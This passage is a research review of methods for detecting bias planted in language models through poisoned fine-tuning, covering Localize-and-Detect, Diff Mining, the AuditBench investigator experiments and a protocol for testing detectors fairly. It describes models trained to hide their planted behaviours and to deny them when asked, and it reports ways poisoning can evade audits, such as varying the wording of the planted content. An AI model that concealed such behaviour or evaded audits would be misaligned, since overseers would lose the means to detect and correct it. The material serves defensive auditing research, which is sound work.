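3. At each position in the continuation, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token.

Both models receive exactly the same text, so any difference in their predictions comes from fine-tuning. The size of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

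JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the fine-tuned and base models' probabilities, and m is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / m(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The score for a task is the average JS over all positions in each continuation, and then over all the task's prompts.

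Suppose that halfway through a line of verse, the fine-tuned model gives "Guatemala" a probability of 40% and the base model gives it practically none, while the relative probabilities of all other words are the same in both models. The average probability of "Guatemala" is then 20%. With natural logarithms, the two KL terms are 0.10 and 0.22, and JS is 0.16. JS would be zero if the two distributions were identical and 0.69 if they had no plausible words in common. Comparing each model with the average also keeps the result finite, whereas KL(p ‖ q) would be infinite if the base model gave zero probability to a word that the fine-tuned model might produce.

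The three highest-scoring tasks go on to Stage B. The poisoned task was among them for 73 of the 108 Llama models, but it came first for only 12. For the other 96, the top task was one of two question-writing tasks. One of these was in every model's ordinary fine-tuning data, and both were in the top three for all eight clean models that the researchers checked. A high score therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on a task, which also happens without poisoning.

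More poisoned examples made the task easier to find. It ranked in the top three for 18 of 36 models with 10 examples and for 30 of 36 with 50.

Stage A doesn't need the whole vocabulary. When it used only the five most probable tokens from each model, plus a single figure for the rest, it ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 76 models. Many commercial interfaces return this information for text the model writes, but some don't return it for text the auditor supplies.

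### Finding the words that recur

For each shortlisted task, the auditor samples three answers per prompt from each model, up to 90 per model. Stage B then lists every string of one to six words in the fine-tuned model's answers. It keeps a string only if it appears in at least three of those answers and in none of the base model's. An answer counts towards that minimum only if the string includes a substantive word that is neither in its prompt nor in any of the base model's answers. Otherwise, a model that repeated its instructions would look poisoned.

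coverage of a string = fine-tuned model's answers that count towards it / all its answers

Stage B flags the task if any string has a coverage of at least 0.60, or 54 of 90 answers. The table shows the results for four poisoned models when the researchers specified which task Stage B should examine.

| Planted content | Task | Answers containing it | Highest-coverage string | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
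| "Guatemala" | Verse | 87% | "guatemala" (0.87) | Yes |
| "The next year is 1997." | Dialogue | 88% | "1997" (0.94) | Yes |
| Any country in Central America | Verse | 52% | "shiny" (0.74) | Yes |
| "Birds" | Verse | 92% | "hello" (0.56) | No |

"Guatemala" is the ideal case. The base model never used the word in its poems, so every poem from the fine-tuned model that mentioned Guatemala counted. "Birds" appeared even more often, but the base model also writes about birds, and a single use in its answers rules the word out. The best remaining string was "hello", which fell just below the threshold. Stage B caught only one of the three models that reliably produced "Birds".

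The Central America model was flagged because "shiny" appeared in 74% of its poems. "Costa Rica" appeared in only 52%, which is below the threshold. "Shiny" had been in three of the ten poisoned training examples and in none of the ordinary ones, and the model had learned to use it often. Of the 64 poisoned models that Stage B flagged, 15 crossed the threshold only because of incidental words like this. These models were correctly flagged, but the auditor would still have to work out what the planted content was.

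A preference for Citroen would probably be more like "Birds" than "Guatemala". If an auditor asks a base model for 90 car-buying guides, at least one is likely to mention Citroen, and Stage B would then ignore the name even if the fine-tuned model recommended Citroen every time. The method is better at finding content that seems out of place than at finding a change in how often a model recommends a familiar brand. To find such a change, an auditor could compare how often each brand appears in the two models' answers, but would then need to test the threshold on clean models.

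### How many poisoned models the audit finds

These are the main results for Llama-3.1-8B. The 30 clean models also include some based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stage A: poisoned task in the top three | 73 of 108 poisoned models |
| Stage B, given the poisoned task: flagged | 64 of 108 poisoned models |
| Stage B on clean models: flagged | 0 of 430 task evaluations |
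| Complete audit: correct task named | 56 of 108 poisoned models |
| Complete audit: wrong task named | 1 of 108 poisoned models |
| Complete audit: flagged | 1 of 30 clean models |

Stage B's AUC of 0.982, measured with the task supplied, looks better than 64 out of 108 because the threshold was higher than it needed to be to exclude these clean models. Sun and colleagues set it at 0.60 because they call an attack successful when the planted content appears in at least 60% of answers, but none of the 430 clean evaluations scored above 0.489.

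Stage B flagged 49 of the 53 models that met this definition of success and 15 of the other 55. Most of the models it missed showed the planted content less often. This is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that mentioned a company's product in half of all relevant answers would still be valuable to that company.

Detection also depended on the kind of writing. With the task supplied, Stage B flagged 31 of 36 models poisoned on verse and 28 of 36 poisoned on dialogue, but only 5 of 36 poisoned on long narratives. The planted content was a small part of the narratives, and only three of the 36 models trained on them learned to produce it reliably. Raising the answer limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the number of narrative models flagged from 5 to 11, but doubled the compute needed for generation.

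Skipping Stage A and searching the answers on all 141 tasks flagged 106 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 21 of the 30 clean ones. The audit named the correct task for only 16 poisoned models. Each extra task is another chance for an innocent word to recur. The full search also took about 31 times as much computing time.

Even when the audit identifies the right task, the auditor may still have to work out what the bias is. Of the 72 models with a fixed word or sentence planted, the audit's first suggestion matched the planted content exactly for 12, and a list of up to ten strings included it for 25. Many of the planted sentences were longer than six words, so the method could recover only parts of them.

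### Why the audit needs a base model

Without the base model's answers, Stage B flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 96 of the 430 clean evaluations, which came from 28 of the 30 clean models. Some phrases, such as "fuel economy" in car reviews, recur in any set of answers to the same kind of request. The base model's answers show which phrases are normal for the task.

They can't show which new phrases come from harmless fine-tuning. The one clean model that the complete audit flagged had learned to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries. In a separate set of 48 clean models, one used "record" in nearly every answer on a task it had trained on, while the base model never used the word there. A person would probably dismiss "make sure" as a stylistic habit and examine "Guatemala" more closely, but a planted phrase could be as ordinary as "make sure".

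The comparison assumes that the base model is clean. If someone planted the text in the pre-training data, both models may have the bias, and subtracting one from the other would hide it. *Localize-and-Detect* therefore tests only for bias introduced during fine-tuning, and a clean result doesn't rule out bias from web text that the base model trained on.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model without needing a list of tasks. It runs both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, subtracts the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The method then records the tokens with the largest increases, and those that appear repeatedly give a rough idea of the fine-tuning subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they include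 "cake".

The method found more tokens related to the subject than the activation differences described earlier, even when the training data contained two ordinary texts for every one on the subject. A GPT-5 auditor was also better at guessing the subject when given this method's tokens. On models with several injected biases, one pass produced tokens related to about a third of the biases.

A language model with a description of the training data judged which tokens were relevant. An auditor without that description might not recognise how the same tokens relate to the training data. Some recurring tokens also reflect formatting. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens from a model trained on cake baking and Python comments, one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

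### Other models, tasks and attacks

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using the same settings and threshold.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task ranked first | 12 | 71 |
| Poisoned task in the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Flagged by Stage B, given the task | 64 | 68 |
| Complete audit: correct task | 56 | 61 |
| Complete audit: wrong task | 1 | 20 |
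| Complete audit: no flag | 51 | 27 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The complete audit flagged more poisoned Qwen models than Llama models, but it named the wrong task in about a quarter of the Qwen flags. Nineteen of those 20 errors pointed to dialogue summaries, the same ordinary training task that caused the false alarm on a clean Qwen model. In those cases, the audit correctly flagged a poisoned model, but probably for the wrong reason, and anyone following up would have investigated the wrong task.

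The researchers also tried Stage A on two attacks from other studies. In virtual prompt injection, poisoned fine-tuning data changes the model's behaviour on one type of request, such as writing Python code. Stage A ranked that type first out of 14 for six of seven poisoned models, and in none of eight comparisons between clean models. Concept-ROT edits a model's weights directly so that prompts about a concept, such as physics, trigger the behaviour the attacker chose. Stage A ranked that concept in the top three of 33 for seven of eight edited models. These tests show that Stage A can help locate the affected requests or concept, but they didn't include the search for what the attacker had planted.

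Results were much worse on two tasks outside the main experiment, very short summaries and explanations of health claims. Stage A shortlisted the poisoned task for only one of 16 models, and the complete audit named a wrong task for six models. Only six of these attacks succeeded, too few to estimate how often the audit would miss such tasks, but the experiment shows that the main results depend on the tasks the researchers chose.

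More varied training data can also hide the poisoned task. The main models trained on ordinary examples from 20 tasks. When the researchers retrained 12 poisoned models with examples from more tasks, correct reports fell from 8 to 2 with 40 tasks and to 1 with 100, although most of the attacks still worked. Lengthening the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought correct reports back to 8, but on the original 12 models it lowered them to 6 and produced 5 wrong ones. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training data was can't tell which shortlist length to use.

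Two other weaknesses concern the list of prompts:

- **Missing task:** when the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit found nothing in 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. In the other eight it named another task, but the string it found was at least related to the planted content, because the bias had spread.
- **Different wording:** the prompts normally used the same instructions as the training examples. When the researchers paraphrased them, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, mostly because the models produced the planted content less often.

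An attacker could also try to evade the audit by varying the wording of the planted content. In one test, training examples rotated between five ways of expressing the same target. Coverage of "1997" fell from 0.92 to 0.42 and the model passed the audit, although it still expressed the target in most answers. But in a later test of 12 models trained on varied wording, only two attacks still succeeded, and the audit detected both. Grouping strings by meaning, which Sun and colleagues suggest as future work, should make this kind of evasion harder.

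### An investigator that chooses its own questions

A fixed list of tasks can't cover everything people ask chatbots. A language model can instead question the suspect model, follow up on odd answers and guess what is wrong with it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such investigators, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble biases that a propagandist or advertiser might plant, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or scepticism towards specific laws on AI. Others include constant flattery and made-up citations.

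All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional model called PRISM-4. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations:** 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents:** 40,000 texts describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder version used only examples of good denials, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of training them and two kinds of denial training gave 56 models.

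The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the suspect model, and in most experiments it had one more tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
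|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues a piece of text without any chat formatting. In user-turn sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues it.

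None of these helped when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. In the batch versions, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the investigator received all the answers at once. The improvement therefore came more from asking many different questions than from the unusual format.

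User-turn sampling was especially good at exposing a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely tried claiming to work at Anthropic. But when the suspect model generated user messages, it often wrote messages from users who made that claim, which gave the investigator something to test. With the batch tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained version, both with the milder denial training. A chatbot fine-tuned on conversations that recommend Citroen for rough roads might similarly generate messages from users who ask about rough roads.

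Extra information sometimes made the investigator worse at finding the bias. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. One model became steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. The summaries explicitly described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them.

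White-box tools helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder denial training, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger denial training.

### Why training on documents leaves more to find

With batch text completion, the investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder denial training, and in 82.6% with the stronger kind. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger denial training, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

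This is probably because the documents describe the behaviour in words. If an auditor gives the start of a document to a model trained on thousands of reports that PRISM-4 favours Russia, the model can complete it with another report that states the bias. Demonstrations only show the behaviour, so the auditor has to work out what many answers have in common. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to.

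Planted web comments are documents too, but they praise Citroen without saying anything about the model. Text completion might produce more praise of Citroen, but an investigator would have to notice it among hundreds of completions on other subjects. The 86.6% is therefore probably too optimistic for this kind of poisoning.

All of these rates also come from models with a planted behaviour, and the investigator had ten guesses, so they don't show how often it would accuse a clean model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does use controls. Its method gives a suspect model a further, restricted round of fine-tuning, which makes any hidden behaviour more noticeable. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from Qwen3-14B. In another experiment, it could tell apart models that differed only in whether they had the hidden behaviour,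 but neither prefilling nor asking the model to write as someone other than the assistant could do so.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that loyalties a model shows only in narrow circumstances are harder to find with black-box audits.

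## How to test a detector fairly

A detector's reported score depends partly on how its developers tested it. Sun and colleagues describe their tests of *Localize-and-Detect* in enough detail for a reader to recalculate the results under different testing choices. One of these choices raises Stage B's recall from 59% to 92% without changing the method.

### Which models count as positive

All 108 poisoned Llama models were trained on planted content, but only 53 expressed it in at least 60% of their answers on the target task. An auditor could reasonably count all 108 models as positive, or only those 53. The table shows results for Stage B (the search for recurring strings) when the task is supplied, and for the complete audit, which has to find the task first.

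| Poisoned models counted as positive | Stage B: AUC | Stage B: recall | Complete audit: correct task named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 108 | 0.982 | 59% (64) | 52% (56) |
| The 53 that express the content in at least 60% of answers | 1.000 | 92% (49) | 85% (45) |
| The 55 that express it less often | 0.966 | 27% (15) | 20% (11) |

Even a weakly affected model usually scores higher than a clean one, so the AUC hardly changes. Recall depends on how many affected models reach the threshold of 0.60, and most of the 55 don't.

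The AUC of 1.000 excludes those 55 models. If they counted as negatives because they aren't very biased, 15 of Stage B's 64 flags on poisoned models would become false positives.

Someone deciding whether to buy from a data supplier again should count all 108, because a supplier that slipped Citroen advertisements into a dataset did so whether or not the model learned to repeat them. For someone deciding whether to release a chatbot, a definition based on its answers is better, because those are what customers will see. The cutoff should be the smallest effect that would matter to those customers, which is probably well below 60%.

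The two definitions differ most when an attack fails. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 18 poisoned models at a low learning rate, and none expressed the planted content in more than 27.8% of its answers. Stage B flagged none of them, which is a recall of zero for the data buyer, although the models produced very little planted content for the chatbot's developer to find.

Another problem with the 92% is that the label and the detector's score come from the same 90 answers. Suppose "Guatemala" appears in 70% of those answers and in none of the base model's. Stage B's score is the share of answers that contain the most common new string, so it must be at least 0.70, and Stage B has to flag the model. Of the 53 models, 35 were like this, and the researchers point out that detection follows directly from the definitions. Stage B detected 49 of the 53 models on the original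 answers, and 48 and 45 on two fresh sets. A fairer test would label each model from one set of answers and run the detector on another.

Labels also depend on how the researchers query the models. When they doubled the maximum answer length, 60 models met the 60% criterion instead of 53. When they reworded the instructions, 36 models met it, compared with 52 in the same run with the original wording. String matching can also miss positives. Sun and colleagues note in *PoisonForge* that a search for "Guatemala" doesn't count "Guatemalan".

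### Clean models that trained on the same task

Ideally, a clean model differs from the poisoned one only in the poison. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using detectors of malicious Android apps. One detector had a recall of 96% when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but only 85% when both came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was one of the five most useful features for recognising a harmless app. Blind baselines expose the same kind of shortcut in membership tests.

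A detector might flag a poisoned chatbot because of the task it was trained on rather than its bias. For example, a model fine-tuned on fifty car-buying guides that promote Citroen has also learned to write car-buying guides. The right control is a clean model fine-tuned on the same fifty requests with honest answers. Sun and colleagues call this a matched clean model, and they made theirs by using the original answers in place of the poisoned ones.

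Honest examples alone can raise a task's rank substantially. In the low-learning-rate experiment, doubling them from 50 to 100 moved the target task from 50th to 27th, from 36th to 23rd and from 6th to 3rd in Stage A's ranking of 141 tasks. Without clean controls, a similar rise in a poisoned model would look like evidence of poisoning. Stage A also seems to respond to the poison, because the task ranked higher in the poisoned model than in its matched clean model in 17 of 18 comparisons.

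Comparison with matched clean models also prevents the opposite mistake, blaming poison for the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. A language model judge gave the base model's verse an average score of 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2. The matched clean models scored 0.81 to 0.89 lower, and every poisoned model scored within 0.10 of its match. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from fine-tuning on this task and the ordinary data, not from the planted content.

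Even these controls are imperfect, because the honest and poisoned answers differ in style. The honest ones came from an existing collection of tasks, while a language model wrote the poisoned ones. The difference matters because Stage B flagged some models only for incidental words such as "shiny". Someone could measure how often such words cause a false alarm by training another set of clean models on answers that the same language model wrote without the planted content.

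Sun and colleagues also wrote two of Stage B's rules after inspecting false positives on the clean models, so they say these models aren't an independent test of those rules. Arp and colleagues call this data snooping, and found it at least partly present in 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. Sun and colleagues later trained six new matched clean models, and the audit flagged none. That is encouraging, but zero out of six is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%.

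### Why 430 evaluations are not 430 tests

The 430 clean evaluations in which Stage B raised no false alarm came from only 30 models, about 14 each. A verbal habit from fine-tuning may appear on several tasks, so evaluations of the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

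design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of evaluations per model, and ρ is the correlation between evaluations of the same model. Dividing 430 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. The correlations in this table are assumptions.

| Correlation within a model | Independent tests | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 184 | 2.0% |
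| 0.5 | 56 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 11% |

If the correlation is 1, each model counts as a single observation, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Unless someone has measured the correlation, 30 is the safe sample size.

Counting by model makes sense even without any correlation, because auditors accuse models rather than individual tasks. The error rate per model can be very different from the rate per evaluation. Without the base model's answers, Stage B flagged 22% of the clean evaluations but 93% of the clean models.

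The 30 models aren't fully independent. The search of all 141 tasks flagged 21 models, and 20 of those had their highest score on the same dialogue-summary task, which was in the shared training data. Researchers would learn less from another clean model trained on that data than from one trained on different data.

Three runs of the audit on each of 48 other clean models raised four false alarms, three of them on the same model. The average false-alarm rate of 2.8% per run is a reasonable estimate, but its uncertainty should be based on 48 models rather than 144 audits, because repeated audits of the same model aren't independent.

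The same caution applies to recall. The 108 poisoned models cover only three target tasks, and Stage B did far better on verse and dialogue than on long narratives, so the 59% average is a poor guide to a fourth task, such as car-buying guides. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, models or tasks) for the usual corrections to work well. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% error rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

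### Results under changed conditions

Detectors often look good on benchmarks where every poisoned model was trained in a similar way. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors that found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a public benchmark. They trained new models either more or less intensely on the poisoned data. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both changes made the backdoor harder to find than the default training did, and in one case recall fell from 100% to zero. These were small text classifiers with triggers, so the numbers don't apply to biased chatbots, but anyone who poisons a chatbot can vary the training in the same way.

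Sun and colleagues tried several changes on the same 12 combinations of task and planted content:

| Condition | Detected by Stage B, given the task | Correct task named by the complete audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Llama 8B, 20 ordinary tasks in the training data | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 40 ordinary tasks | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 100 ordinary tasks | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Chat conversations instead of ordinary tasks | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
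| Smaller model: Llama 3B | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Larger model from another family: Qwen 14B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Stage B works in every row, so the failures come from Stage A leaving the poisoned task off its shortlist. Testing only the complete audit would not have shown the researchers which stage to fix.

With 40 or 100 ordinary tasks, a ten-task shortlist brings the count back to 8, but it isn't fair to choose that length because of this result and then cite the same 12 models as evidence for it. The longer list also flagged three of eight clean models in the main experiment, while the shorter one flagged none.

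The Llama 3B result shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a finding on one model holds for related models. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the surrogate fallacy and report finding it in more than 20% of 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security.

The most damaging change was removing the poisoned task from the list of candidates. The audit then passed 100 poisoned models as clean, including 49 it had previously got right. A safer audit would report that it couldn't reach a verdict. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such cases from Stage A's scores, and decided in advance that it should abstain in at least half of them. It abstained for 2 of the 108 models, so they reported the attempt as a failure.

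### Precision in a real audit

The complete audit flagged 57 of the 108 poisoned models, including one for which it named the wrong task, and 1 of 30 clean models. The figures below are calculated from these counts with the precision formula and give the share of flagged models that would be poisoned. Sun and colleagues did not measure these shares.

| Share of audited models that are poisoned | Precision | Range, given the uncertain false positive rate |
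|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 76% to 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 26% to 91% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% to 47% |

The ranges come from the 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 30, which runs from 0.6% to 17%. The usual textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives an impossible lower limit of −3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that method with fewer than a few hundred data points. Sound methods can also give different results. The exact interval used earlier for the same count starts at 0.1%, which would raise the top of the last range from 47% to 86%.

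Testing more poisoned models would barely narrow these ranges, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having so few clean models. The recall of 57 in 108 has an interval of 43% to 62%, and varying recall across that interval moves the 14% only between 12% and 16%.

The clean set also mixes two model families, while the 108 poisoned models are all Llama. The audit's one false alarm was on a Qwen model, and it flagged none of the 12 clean Llama models. Zero in 12 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 24%, so precision for Llama models at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

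If 1% of models are poisoned, the detector's false positive rate would have to be below 0.53% for half of its flags to be correct. Showing that would require testing nearly 700 varied clean models without a false alarm. Each model takes about 30 minutes to fine-tune and 13 to audit, so the test would take roughly 500 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 275 for all the *PoisonForge* experiments. That seems affordable for a large lab, but most outside auditors would struggle to pay for it.

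Other security researchers have faced this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that network intrusion detectors need very low false alarm rates. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and very few achieve 1 in 1,000.

A stricter threshold can make precision look better than it is. If the researchers raised it until the audit flagged none of the 30 clean models, 27 correct reports would remain and precision would appear to be 100%. But at that threshold the audit still flags one of the 48 other clean models in every run. With that false-positive rate, precision at 1% prevalence is about 11%, slightly worse than before.

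### A protocol for reporting results

Researchers testing a detector of absorbed bias could follow these steps:

1. **Fix the rules first.** Write down what counts as a positive, the threshold, the shortlist length and what result would count as failure. Choose these settings on development models, and train new models for the final test.
2. **Test on unseen types of bias.** Sun and colleagues chose their way of ranking suspicious words on 24 models and checked it on 48 others, but both groups had the same general kinds of planted content. Someone who develops a detector on names and years should test it on something else, such as a preference for Citroen or a political slant, and on new tasks.
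3. **Include a null test.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The equivalent here is to audit a base model against itself, in addition to matched clean models.
4. **Use several seeds, for training as well as for generating answers.** Three sets of answers gave 56, 55 and 53 correct reports, which looks stable, but 14 models changed between right and wrong. In a variant of Stage A that used randomly sampled text, one seed led to false alarms on three of 12 clean models and another to none.
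5. **Calculate intervals by model.** For AUC and recall, resample whole models along with all their evaluations, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for other clustered data. If some models share the same planted content, resample them together. For rare false alarms, use a Wilson or exact interval, because resampling a set with no false alarms can only produce zero.
6. **Report precision at stated recalls and prevalences.** Recalls of 50% and 80% and prevalences of 50%, 10% and 1% would cover most uses. Where no threshold gives the recall, write "not reached". That applies to *Localize-and-Detect* at 80% recall, because its correct task reports stop at 67%. Publish each model's score so that readers can calculate precision for the prevalence they expect.
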